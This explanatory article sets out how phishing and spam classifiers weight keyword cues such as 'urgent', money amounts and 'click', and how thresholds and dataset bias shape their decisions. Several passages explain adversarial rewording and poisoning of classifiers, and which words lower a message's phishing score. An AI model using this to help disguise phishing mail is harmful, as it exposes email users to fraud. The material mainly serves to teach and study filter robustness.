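# How Keyword Cues Drive Text Classifiers, and What Adversarial Rewording Does to Their Decisions

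## How a text classifier turns words into a decision

Text classification sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories. Moderators use it to find abusive posts, and email providers use it to keep unwanted mail out of inboxes. The two main kinds of unwanted mail are spam and phishing. Spam is unsolicited bulk mail, much of it advertising. Phishing is mail that impersonates a trusted sender, such as a bank or an employer, to obtain passwords or money. A filter for either kind chooses between two labels. By convention, the label for unwanted mail is called "positive", so a positive email is one that the filter labels as spam or phishing.

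Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, described the content filters of their day as searching for keyword patterns that people wrote and tuned by hand. A modern filter instead learns how much weight to give each word from emails that people have already labelled, and some words get a lot of weight. A keyword cue is a word or short phrase, such as "urgent" or a sum of money, whose presence changes the classifier's output. Someone who wants a phishing email to get through therefore has a reason to say the same thing in other words. Adversarial rewording is changing a text's wording, while keeping its meaning and true label, in order to change the classifier's decision. Whether it works depends on how the classifier calculates a label from the words.

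### From word counts to a probability

Logistic regression over a "bag of words", one of the simplest text classifiers, ignores word order. It has a vocabulary of perhaps tens of thousands of words, and it counts how often each one occurs in a message. For "Please pay the invoice today", the list of counts, x, has a 1 in five places and a 0 everywhere else. "Today, please pay the invoice" has the same x. The model also has a weight for each word (O'Connor, 2024, *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*). In a phishing classifier, a positive weight counts as evidence for phishing and a negative weight as evidence against it.

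The classifier multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the bias, which is the score of an empty message:

z = w·x + b

Here w is the list of weights, and w·x is shorthand for the sum of the products. The score z is the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step, the sigmoid function, squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

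The result p is the probability of phishing. Solving the formula for z gives z = ln(p/(1−p)), so the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means even odds, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the invoice message's five weights and the bias add up to 1.5, the odds are about 4.5 to 1 and p is about 0.82.

A classifier's inputs can include more than word counts. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), works through a film review with six hand-made features. The review contains three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5 each) and two from a list of negative ones (weight −5 each). The other four features are whether "no" occurs, the number of first- and second-person pronouns, whether there is an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length. The logit is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70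 that the review is favourable. Length adds 2.93 to the logit, whether or not it is relevant to the reviewer's opinion. Without it, the logit would be −2.1 and the review would be classified as unfavourable.

Finally, the filter compares p with a threshold and assigns the positive label only if p is higher. The invoice message, at 0.82, counts as phishing with a threshold of 0.5 but goes through to the inbox with a threshold of 0.9.

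### Boundary and margin

The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score lies exactly at the threshold. A threshold t corresponds to a logit of z = ln(t/(1−t)), which is 0 for t = 0.5 and ln 9, or about 2.2, for t = 0.9. If the vocabulary had only two words, you could plot each message by its two word counts, and the boundary would be a straight line. With three words it would be a plane. With thousands of words the boundary is still flat, because the equation is still linear.

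A text's margin is its logit minus the logit at the threshold. The invoice message has a margin of 1.5 when the threshold is 0.5, and −0.7 when the threshold is 0.9. The margin's sign indicates which side of the boundary the text is on, and its size is how much the logit would have to change before the label changed.

A classifier's decision can change without any rewording when the margin between its two leading classes is small. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 classifiers on public datasets of sentiment, emotion and news topics. They then ran the same texts through the trained models under different technical settings, such as the number of texts processed at once (the batch size) and the precision of stored numbers. Repeating a run with identical settings reproduced the logits exactly. With a lower-precision number format, changing the batch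 size shifted probabilities by as much as 56.7 percentage points. Yet changes that affected only the numerical execution altered labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied.

In one setting, however, labels changed across a wide range of confidence. Computers pad short texts with filler so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and in some models the amount of filler changed the position number attached to every real word. The model then received a different input, although the text was the same. In an experiment on rewording, a careless researcher could mistake this software effect for an effect of the words.

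### The same arithmetic inside a neural network

A bag of words cannot tell "the bank will never ask for your password, so call us" from the same words in a more sinister order. A neural classifier processes the words in context. The text passes through many layers of computation, which end in a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the text as a whole. This list is the text's embedding, h. Delaforge, Azé and colleagues (2022), in *EBBE-Text*, a tool for exploring such models, treat the last layer of the network as the classifier and all the layers before it as an encoder, whose only job is to produce h. The last layer is then the familiar formula with h in the place of the word counts:

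z = w·h + b

The sigmoid and the threshold work as before, but the weights no longer correspond to individual words. The entries of h have no predefined meanings, and the effect of "urgent" on the logit depends on the words around it.

In the embedding space, the boundary is again a plane perpendicular to the weights w. The distance from a text's embedding to that plane equals the size of its margin divided by the length of w, so for a given model the size of the margin is proportional to the distance.

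*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundaries for many classes. Each class m has its own weights and bias, and the boundary between classes m and n lies where (w_m − w_n)·h + (b_m − b_n) = 0, provided no other class scores higher. Each pair of classes can contribute one flat piece of boundary, and the pieces divide the space into cells.

They also extend the definition to large language models, which write an answer word by word. For these models, the boundary consists of the prompts for which the two most probable answers are equally probable. Computing this boundary directly is infeasible for free text, because by their count one mid-sized model has about 10^169,790 possible outputs, each with its own region. A filter that uses a language model to choose between two labels avoids the problem, because the difference between the labels' log-probabilities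 serves as the logit.

### Scattered points, flat plane

A message can only move across the flat plane in jumps. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, so it can receive only a finite number of texts, and each produces one point. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use the term "holes" for the places in a model's internal space that no text produces. They studied activation steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen list of numbers directly to a model's internal state, and proved that the altered state almost surely matches no prompt.

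*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the standard design of language model, two different prompts end in different internal states, except in cases that have probability zero when training starts from random weights. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state. Two paraphrases of one message therefore have different embeddings, which may fall on opposite sides of the plane.

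The gaps exist between single words too. Some training methods add small worst-case nudges to each word's embedding, and *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that the nudged embeddings typically no longer correspond to any word in the dictionary. Likewise, one can calculate the point on the boundary nearest to any message, and EBBE-Text draws its pictures using calculated points of this kind. But almost certainly no sentence lies at that point, so an attacker, who can only move from one real sentence to another, cannot reach it.

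Two sentences that mean the same to a reader may fall on opposite sides of a classifier's decision boundary, while a large change of wording may leave the label unchanged. *perturber* (2026), which presents a service for making small edits to test language models, documents the effect in question answering. A doubled space, a typo or a swap between easily confused words could change an answer, even though a separate model judged each edited text equivalent in meaning to the original. The word swaps changed around fifty answers on each model but barely altered overall accuracy, because about as many wrong answers became right as right ones became wrong.

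### Two kinds of error and their price

A filter's two possible errors are false positives, which are legitimate emails that it flags, and false negatives, which are phishing emails that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that the filter flags. Recall is the share of phishing emails that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged emails that are phishing.

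Because most mail is legitimate, a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 emails are phishing, a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 95 of them but also flags 99 legitimate emails, so its precision is just under half. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), a comparison of phishing detectors, notes that a detector with high recall and poor precision sends too many legitimate messages to analysts for manual review. Language models that work alone as phishing classifiers often have this problem, according to *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026).

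Moving the threshold trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails with scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, and a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first. Raising the threshold can never add false positives or remove false negatives.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues derived the right threshold from the costs. Say that blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through. The filter should then flag a message only when the odds of spam exceed λ, which means a probability above λ/(1+λ), or a logit above ln λ. How bad a false positive is depends on what happens to the flagged message, and they set out three cases:

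| What the filter does with a flagged message | λ | Threshold | Logit at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks it and leaves it in the mailbox | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Returns it and asks the sender to resend | 9 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Deletes it | 999 | 0.999 | 6.9 |

The last row is severe because their test collection held 481 spam messages among 2,893, so at λ = 999 deleting a single legitimate message would count as worse than using no filter. The thresholds also depend on accurate probabilities. If a model's 0.9 does not correspond to a 90% chance, the formula puts the boundary in the wrong place.

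False positives can block legitimate email. For a week in February 2026, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online quarantined legitimate messages as phishing. In its notice, *EX1227432* (2026), the company traced the fault to an updated rule about web links, so a classifier of wording was not at fault. In May 2025, a machine learning model caused the service to flag messages from Gmail as spam, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*.

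### When a decision "shifts"

People use the word "shift" for two different events. Rewording a text gives it a new logit, which may change the sign of the margin, while the weights, bias and threshold stay the same. Retraining the classifier or choosing another threshold moves the boundary, so an unchanged message is labelled by a new rule. The Exchange Online fault was the second kind, since the rule changed on 5 February while ordinary mail stayed the same.

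The American standards agency, NIST (2025), makes a matching distinction between attacks. In an evasion attack, such as adversarial rewording, the attacker alters the input to an already trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with the training, for example by planting examples in the data, and so moves the decision boundary.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked several models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without a passage of unrelated text. They measured the margin as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The margin with the extra text was roughly a linear function of the margin without it. For one model and one set of questions, the slope was 0.55 and the intercept −1.05, so a question needed an original margin above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, to keep its "yes". The answers that flipped were mostly those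 with small original margins. The paper calls this a shift of the boundary from 0 to a new value.

The model was frozen throughout, so only the input changed, and the cut-off for the new margins was still 0. Saying that the text moved predicts the same flips as saying that the boundary moved, but the two descriptions lead to different repairs. If the text moved, the added words are the place to look, but if the boundary moved, the model's owner can restore the old weights or threshold.

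Retraining a neural model usually changes the encoder along with the last layer, so the same message gets a new embedding and is measured against a new plane. Even so, if the words are identical and the label is different, either the boundary has moved or the serving software has affected the result in the way that Kasa and colleagues measured. To isolate the effect of rewording, an experimenter has to score both versions of a message with the same weights, threshold and technical settings.

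## How much an urgency word or a sum of money moves the probability

In a fixed classifier, a word's effect on the probability that a message is phishing depends on the word's weight and on the message's score without it. The word "urgent" can add 22 percentage points in one email and only 1 point in another.

### Where a word's weight comes from

Naive Bayes, a method that spam filters have used since the 1990s, finds its weights by counting. From a set of labelled emails, it works out what share of all the words in the phishing emails is "urgent", and does the same for the legitimate emails. Say that the shares are 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000. Then "urgent" is three times as frequent in phishing, and by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating odds on new evidence, each occurrence triples the odds that an email is phishing. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent pieces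 of evidence and simply multiplies their ratios:

P(phishing | message) / P(legitimate | message) = P(phishing) / P(legitimate) × the product of P(word | phishing) / P(word | legitimate) over all the words

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

z = ln [P(phishing) / P(legitimate)] + the sum of ln [P(word | phishing) / P(word | legitimate)]

This is z = w·x + b again, where the bias b is the logarithm of the odds before reading the message, and a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequencies in the two classes. For "urgent" that is ln 3, or about 1.1. A word that is equally frequent in both classes has a weight of 0. Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003) point out in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* that the naive Bayes boundary has the same form as that of logistic regression, so the two methods differ only in how they choose the weights.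 The bias cancels when you subtract one message's score from another's, as *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows, so only the words that differ between them matter.

If a rare word never occurs in the legitimate emails, the ratio has a zero denominator, and a single occurrence of the word would decide a message's label regardless of the other words. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add 1 to every count. Suppose the phishing and legitimate emails contain the same total number of words. If "urgent" occurs 32 times in the phishing emails and 10 times in the legitimate ones, its weight is ln(33/11), which is again 1.1. A word with counts of 5 and 0 gets ln(6/1), or 1.8. The classifier ignores words that did not appear in its training data.

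Logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights instead of computing them from counts. Training compares the model's probabilities with the true labels and adjusts all the weights together in small steps to improve the match. Raising a feature with weight w by 1 multiplies the odds by e^w if the other features stay the same. This factor is called the odds ratio.

### A toy classifier

A toy classifier with four cues and invented weights is enough to show how the arithmetic behaves.

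| Part of the score | Adds to the logit | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept (the bias) | −2.0 | |
| "urgent" | +1.1 | 3.0 |
| A money amount | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| "click" | +0.9 | 2.5 |
| "meeting" | −1.6 | 0.2 |

An email with none of the cues scores −2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. An email with the first three scores −2.0 + 1.1 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 1.5, for a probability of 0.82. If the same email also mentions a meeting, the score drops to −0.1 and the probability to 0.48, just under a threshold of 0.5.

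"Urgent" always adds 1.1 to the logit, but what it adds to the probability varies:

| What else is in the message | Logit without and with "urgent" | Probability without and with "urgent" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other cue | −2.0 → −0.9 | 0.12 → 0.29 | 17 points |
| A money amount and "click" | 0.4 → 1.5 | 0.60 → 0.82 | 22 points |
| Enough other evidence for a logit of 4 | 4.0 → 5.1 | 0.98 → 0.99 | about 1 point |

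The cause is the shape of the sigmoid, an S-curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope at any point is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.1 at the toy model's starting point of 0.12, and less than 0.02 at a logit of 4. Because the slope never exceeds 0.25, a word can move the probability by at most a quarter of its weight. The word "urgent" can add at most 27 points, when it moves a message from a logit of −0.55 to +0.55. The money amount can add up to 36 points.

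At the top of the curve, "urgent" adds only 1 point to the probability, but it still triples the odds, from about 55 to 1 to about 164 to 1, and cuts the chance that the email is legitimate from 1.8% to 0.6%. A filter with a threshold of 0.99 would flag the email with the word and let it through without it.

The size of a probability gain is therefore a poor guide to whether a word changes the label. With a threshold of 0.5, "urgent" changes the label only if the message's margin without the word is between −1.1 and 0. The 17-point gain doesn't change the label because it raises the probability only to 0.29, and the 22-point gain doesn't because the probability was already 0.60. In an email whose only other cue is a money amount, "urgent" raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.65, which does change the label.

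### Repetition, length and words that travel together

The toy classifier counts words, so repeating "urgent" five times adds 5.5 to an email's logit, which raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.97 without any other cue. Naive Bayes also adds the full weight for each repetition, as though each were independent evidence. In real text repetitions are not independent, because a writer who has used a word once is likely to use it again. Rennie and colleagues compared word counts in real documents with the naive Bayes model's predictions. Under the model, the chance that a word of average frequency occurs nine times in one document is about 1 in 10^21, but the real rate was about 1 in 20,000. They replace the count f with log(1+f), which in base 2 leaves counts of 0 and 1 unchanged and shrinks larger ones. Five mentions of "urgent" would then add 2.8. Another common variant counts only whether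 a word occurs, so five mentions add 1.1. Jurafsky and Martin report that this often works better for sentiment and several other tasks.

Length matters even without repetition, because every extra word adds its own small weight. Suppose an email contains forty different words, each only 1.1 times as frequent in phishing as in legitimate mail. No reader would find any of them suspicious, and each has a weight of only about 0.1. Together they add about 4 to the logit, which raises the toy model's starting probability from 0.12 to about 0.88. *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* (Kołcz and Yih, 2007) studies this overconfidence in spam filtering, where highly confident errors are especially harmful because no reasonable threshold catches them. The paper scales the word values in each message so that they add up to 1. This turns the sum of the words' log-odds into an average,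 which cannot exceed the largest of them, so a message made only of ambiguous words can no longer get an extreme score. However, one strong cue then counts for less in a long message than in a short one.

Naive Bayes counts evidence twice when two words nearly always occur together. In an example from Rennie and colleagues, a classifier has to separate documents about Boston from those about San Francisco. "San" and "Francisco" each have their own weight, so every mention of San Francisco counts double. A document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times gets the label "San Francisco".

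Logistic regression is less prone to this error because it fits all the weights at once. If two features always occur together, it splits the weight between them (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Logistic Regression*). Suppose that "urgent" never appeared without "immediately" in the training emails. Naive Bayes would give each word 1.1 and the pair 2.2, while logistic regression might give each 0.55. The total would then be right, but neither weight would show how strongly each word alone is associated with phishing. A small weight in logistic regression can mean that the word is weak evidence or that the weight is split with another word that tends to appear with it.

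### Persuasion words in 82,078 emails

Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026), in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, measured such weights for whole groups of words. They used 82,078 emails from six public collections, 42,845 of them malicious (phishing, spam and fraud) and 39,233 legitimate. They wrote lists of words and short phrases by hand for cues such as urgency ("immediately", "act now"), authority ("your manager", "IT department"), trust, greed and fear, and calculated what share of each email's words was on each list. They then trained a logistic regression on these shares alone, after dropping three lists whose huge coefficients looked like quirks of the dataset.

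Shares vary more from email to email for some lists than for others, so the main version of the model expresses each share in standard deviations, a measure of typical spread. The last column shows the probability an email would have if it started at 0.5 and one list's share rose by one standard deviation.

| Word list | Coefficient | Odds ratio | From 0.50 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.701 | 2.02 | 0.67 |
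| Greed | +0.466 | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Excitement | +0.343 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Urgency | +0.228 | 1.26 | 0.56 |
| Authority | −0.084 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Fear | −0.500 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Neutral, formal wording | −0.958 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Fear words lower the probability, although threats are common in phishing. Hamid and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this happens because the fear list contains everyday office words such as "risk", "problem" and "error", and because much of the malicious mail in the collection offers rewards instead of threats.

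Urgency is a weak cue, even though its coefficient is +12.58 in the version of the paper's model without rescaling. The feature is the share of an email's words that are urgency terms, so the coefficient multiplies the odds by about 290,000 only when an email goes from having no urgency words to containing nothing else. In the real emails, urgency terms made up 0.38% of the words in the average malicious message and 0.22% in the average legitimate one. That difference adds 0.02 to the logit, which moves the probability by at most half a percentage point. One urgency word in a 100-word email adds 0.13 to the logit, or about 3 percentage points where the probability curve is steepest.

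The odds ratio of 1.26 is for an increase of one standard deviation. Comparing the two versions of the model gives an estimate of its size: dividing 0.228 by 12.58 gives 0.018, or roughly two urgency terms per hundred words. The estimate is approximate because training penalises large weights, and the penalty affects the two versions differently.

The difference in urgency between malicious and legitimate emails is almost certainly not due to chance (p ≈ 10^−16), but it is small. If you drew one email of each kind at random, the malicious one would have the larger share of urgency words only 2.7 percentage points more often than the legitimate one would. The p-value is so low because there are more than 65,000 training emails, enough to make nearly any difference statistically significant. Hamid and colleagues note that ordinary mail is also full of deadlines. This limits how much urgency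 words can help a classifier tell the two kinds apart.

The lexicon model makes a poor filter. The version with the raw coefficients caught 7,392 of 8,569 malicious test emails (86%) but also flagged 3,978 of 7,847 legitimate ones (51%). The version with rescaled features still flagged 46% of the legitimate emails. On mail with 1% phishing, the first version would raise nearly 60 false alarms for each phishing email it caught. A logistic regression that used the emails' full vocabulary correctly classified 98.5% of the test emails.

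The intercept probably explains much of the problem. Many emails contain few or none of the listed words, so their shares are near zero and their scores stay close to the intercept. Reconstructed roughly from the published averages and coefficients, the intercept is about +0.2, partly because malicious emails were slightly in the majority. An email with no cues would then have a probability of about 0.55 of being malicious, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. Legitimate emails are not flagged if they contain enough formal or office vocabulary to lower the score, but a plain two-line note from a colleague may not contain enough.

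### Why the ranking travelled better than the threshold

Hamid and colleagues also tested the model on unfamiliar mail by training it on five of the six collections and testing it on the one left out, for each collection in turn. They measured the ranking with the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random malicious email scores higher than a random legitimate one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The mean ROC-AUC over the four collections that contain both classes was 0.71, close to the 0.73 from an ordinary random split. But accuracy at the standard threshold fell as low as 0.29 on one collection.

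Adding the same constant to every logit explains how this can happen. The order of the emails stays the same, so the ROC-AUC does not change, but every email moves relative to the threshold. One common source of such a constant is a difference in class balance. Guidance from the statistics software company SAS states the rule: if the sample contains too many cases of one class, the odds ratios are still right, but the intercept is wrong, and so is every probability calculated from it. *Rare Events*, a set of online statistics notes, gives the correction:

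corrected b = b − ln [ (1−τ)/τ × y/(1−y) ]

Here y is the share of phishing in the training data and τ is its share in the mail the filter will receive. If the toy classifier was trained on a sample that was half phishing and was then used on mail with 1% phishing, its intercept should fall by ln 99, or 4.6. The logit of the email with three cues would drop from 1.5 to −3.1, and its probability from 0.82 to 0.04. "Urgent" would still triple the odds, and the ranking of the emails would not change.

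Class balance cannot explain the worst result, though. The Nazario collection, where accuracy was 0.29, contains only malicious emails, so the model caught 29% of them, compared with 86% in the ordinary test. Changing the proportion of phishing would not change that share, because each phishing email would still get the same score. The wording of the Nazario emails must therefore differ from that of the malicious emails in the other five collections. The ranking also has limits. ROC-AUC was 0.84 on one collection but only 0.62 on the largest, and it is undefined for a collection with a single class.

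### Weights from scam texts and phishing emails

A study of mobile-money scams in Ghana shows that a sum of money is not always a warning sign. Mobile money is a payment service that runs on phone accounts, and fraudsters text its users to get their PINs or persuade them to transfer funds. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scam Messages in Ghana*, Salifu and Nantogmah (2026) collected 220 text messages from users, 140 of them scams. Before training, they replaced every amount in Ghanaian cedis with one placeholder so that the classifier would learn a single weight for any mention of money instead of a separate weight for each amount.

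The paper ranks words by the logarithm of the naive Bayes frequency ratio. The words that pointed most strongly to a scam included "send", "please send", "claim", "deposit" and "processing". Those that pointed most strongly to a legitimate message included "balance", "successful", "credited to" and "do not share", which come from the operators' own receipts and security warnings. The paper describes the scam words as urgency language, but they are mostly commands.

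Money amounts occur in genuine payment receipts as well as in scams, which brings their frequency ratio closer to 1 and their naive Bayes weight closer to 0. The money placeholder ranked high in a second model, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and can use combinations of words. That model's only mistake on the 44 test messages was labelling a genuine transaction alert as a scam. Salifu and Nantogmah suggest that "send", the money placeholder and the large amount in the message caused the error. The size of the amount is unlikely to have contributed, because the preprocessing removes all figures, so the model can't distinguish a large sum from a small one.

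Naive Bayes made no mistakes on the same 44 messages and was 96.6% accurate in repeated tests within the training data. But with so few messages, the weights depend heavily on the smoothing. Salifu and Nantogmah add 0.5 to the counts instead of 1. If a word has counts of 5 and 0 and the two classes have equal totals, this raises its weight from 1.8 to 2.4, which nearly doubles the odds ratio.

Researchers at the University of Cincinnati published numerical weights for single words. Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, trained a logistic regression on about 43,000 emails and tested it on about 10,800, with an accuracy of 95.4%. Some of the largest coefficients were:

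| Points to phishing | Coefficient | Points to legitimate mail | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "http" | 7.12 | "enron" | −5.42 |
| "remove" | 5.89 | "schedule" | −3.95 |
| "click" | 4.21 | "attach" | −3.67 |
| "free" | 2.89 | "meeting" | −3.12 |

"Enron" appears because much of the legitimate mail came from that energy company's archive, so such weights may reflect the dataset rather than phishing. Influential words vary between datasets. In *An Efficient Classification Model for Cyber Text* (2025), a decision tree relied on "prize", "claim" and "urgent" in one collection of spam texts, but in another its list of influential words included "stylish", "overtime" and "tax" and not "urgent".

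Sums of money such as "$500" have no weight in the Cincinnati model because the researchers deleted all digits and symbols before training. They kept words such as "free".

A coefficient of 4.21 for "click" seems to dwarf the toy's 0.9, since e^4.21 is about 67. But here too the unit matters. The inputs are TF-IDF values, which multiply a word's frequency in the email by a factor that is larger for words that few emails contain. The model's settings match those of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, which by default also scales each email's list of values to a length of 1. If so, a word in an email of 25 different, equally rare words has a value of 0.2, and in an email of 100 such words a value of 0.1. The weights from the different studies become comparable once you work out what one cue word adds to the logit of a whole message:

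| Classifier and cue | How it measures the cue | Added to the logit, 25-word email | Added to the logit, 100-word email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, "urgent" | Count | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chakravorty and colleagues, "click" | TF-IDF, scaled to length 1 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Hamid and colleagues, one urgency word | Share of all words | 0.50 | 0.13 |

So "click" about doubles the odds in the short email and raises them by half in the long one. Both factors are much closer to the toy's 2.5 than to 67.

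Chakravorty and colleagues also tested the classifier on three emails they wrote. An account-suspension notice with several urgency cues received a phishing probability of 0.94, and a project manager's note about a meeting received 0.01. An advertisement for a weekend sale received 0.90, so the classifier labelled it phishing. To avoid such false alarms, the researchers suggest flagging only emails with a probability above 0.95. That would spare the advertisement, but it would also let the suspension notice through. The two emails have similar logits, 2.8 for the notice and 2.2 for the advertisement.

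## Why classifiers come to rely on single words

A classifier learns its weights from labelled examples, so a word's weight depends partly on how people gathered those examples. The Cincinnati classifier's large weight for "enron" is easy to recognize as a result of the archive the researchers chose. A similar effect on the weight of "urgent" would be harder to recognize, because urgency is plausibly related to phishing.

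### How collecting examples gives a word its weight

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) start from the strong assumption that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" can appear in a sarcastic review or after "not", so a competent reader would not judge a film review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if, for every word, the texts containing it are split equally among the labels. With two labels, p(y | word) = 0.5 for every word. Only combinations of words then carry information about the label, and any link between a single word and a label is spurious.

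Real collections depart from this ideal because people decide what goes into them. Gardner and colleagues model the effect with a simple rule. For example, a collector might draw emails at random from a balanced pool in which "urgent" is equally common in phishing and legitimate mail. If an email is legitimate and contains "urgent", the collector discards it with probability r and draws again, perhaps because it looks like a confusing example. The collector keeps everything else. The rule represents many kinds of bias, such as instructions that prompt people to write particular words, and is not meant as a literal description of how anyone collects data.

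Let f be the share of emails in the pool that contain "urgent", and let A be the probability that the collector ends up with a phishing email containing it. The first draw is such an email with probability f/2. With probability (f/2)·r, the first draw is a legitimate "urgent" email that the collector throws back, and the process starts again. So

A = f/2 + (f/2)·r·A, which gives A = f / (2 − f·r)

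The same reasoning for legitimate emails containing the word gives B = f(1−r) / (2 − f·r). The share of phishing among the collected "urgent" emails is A/(A+B), and most of the terms cancel:

p(phishing | "urgent") = 1 / (2 − r)

Without bias, r is 0 and the share is 0.5. If the collector discards a third of the legitimate "urgent" emails, the share is 0.6. If the collector discards two thirds, it is 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. The toy classifier's weight of 1.1 for "urgent" corresponds to the same odds, so the collector's bias alone could produce that weight, even if the word had no connection with phishing in the pool.

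The formula does not depend on the number of emails collected. Collecting more in the same way brings the measured share closer to 1/(2−r), which makes the bias clearer but not smaller.

Gardner and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a fraction p̂ of those occurrences have the label in question, then

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

measures how many standard errors the share is from an even split.

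| Emails with the word | Phishing among them | Share | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 0.52 | 4.0 |

The word in the top row could easily be unbiased. About 2% of unbiased words would reach a z of 2 by chance, or more than 600 in a vocabulary of 28,000. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 1% by the size of the vocabulary, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then needs a share of 0.75 to count as biased, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 0.525.

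The researchers applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With three labels, an even split would mean that a word appears with each label one third of the time. Earlier researchers had already noticed that "cat" and "sleeping" tend to appear in contradictions. The test also identified very common words, such as "for", "to", "there" and "near", that appear slightly more often with one label than an even split would predict.

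Slight imbalances in how often a word appears with each label affect trained models too. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a neural model trained on SNLI. Compared with the 50 words with the weakest statistical tie to a label, the 50 with the strongest raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". The gap was 2.2 points in a different model trained on a similar collection about a hundredth of the size. They attribute the difference to the amount of data, though the two models also had different designs. They also warn that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

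Having more people write or select the examples only partly helps. Individual habits tend to cancel out, but shared habits, such as using the usual vocabulary of a genre, remain.

### When a word is real evidence

Some of the words a classifier relies on are good evidence for the label, while others only correlate with it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) separates the two by whether, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. In film reviews, "boring" meets this test and "Spielberg" does not, although Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews. A classifier's weights do not show which words meet the test. In the paper's logistic regression, the name of the actor Steven Seagal had a larger negative weight than "failure".

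One automatic method for separating genuine cue words from spurious ones compares pairs of sentences that are alike except for one word. In one pair, a positive review used "refreshing" to describe seeing a certain kind of film where a negative review used "rare", so swapping the word went with a change of label. In a similar pair, replacing "spielberg" with "kevin" did not change the label. A small second classifier learned to sort words into genuine and spurious from the quality and outcome of such matches. It needed only 200 to 300 hand-labelled words, and its ROC-AUC was between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets.

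Wang and Culotta then removed words from the main classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. Where the spurious words pointed to the wrong label, the ROC-AUC rose by up to 20 points on film reviews and up to 30 on book reviews. It fell by about 20 points on reviews where they pointed to the right label. The second group was larger, so overall performance slowly got worse. Spurious words are therefore useful on data that resembles the training data, and a developer who judges a classifier only by its average accuracy has no reason to remove them.

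*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022), a direct reply to *Competency Problems*, argues that balancing single words is not enough to remove spurious links, and that balancing everything would remove what the model has to learn. Its toy collection has four reviews, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the collection passes the competency test. A model can still get every example right by memorising pairs of words, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance pairs, then triples, but once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the labels are random with respect to the text and the model has nothing to learn.

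They also think that many correlations are knowledge worth having. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume so. When the context doesn't give enough information to decide, they would rather the model abstain or ask a question than learn to ignore the usual meaning of words.

This argument is strong for a mail filter. *Competency Problems* is about testing whether a machine understands language, and it accepts that a system that only has to sort reviews, as a filter only has to sort mail, can benefit from the word "amazing". If "urgent" really is more common in the phishing a filter receives than in the legitimate mail, Bayes' rule requires the filter to take the word into account. The disagreement is then about whether the weight on "urgent" reflects the filter's own mail rather than the habits of whoever collected the training data,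 and whether the word still indicates phishing when senders have a reason to choose different words.

### Urgency in honest mail

The evidence supports giving urgency words modest weight. Hamid and colleagues found them only slightly more common in malicious mail, though the pattern looks very different in a purpose-built collection.

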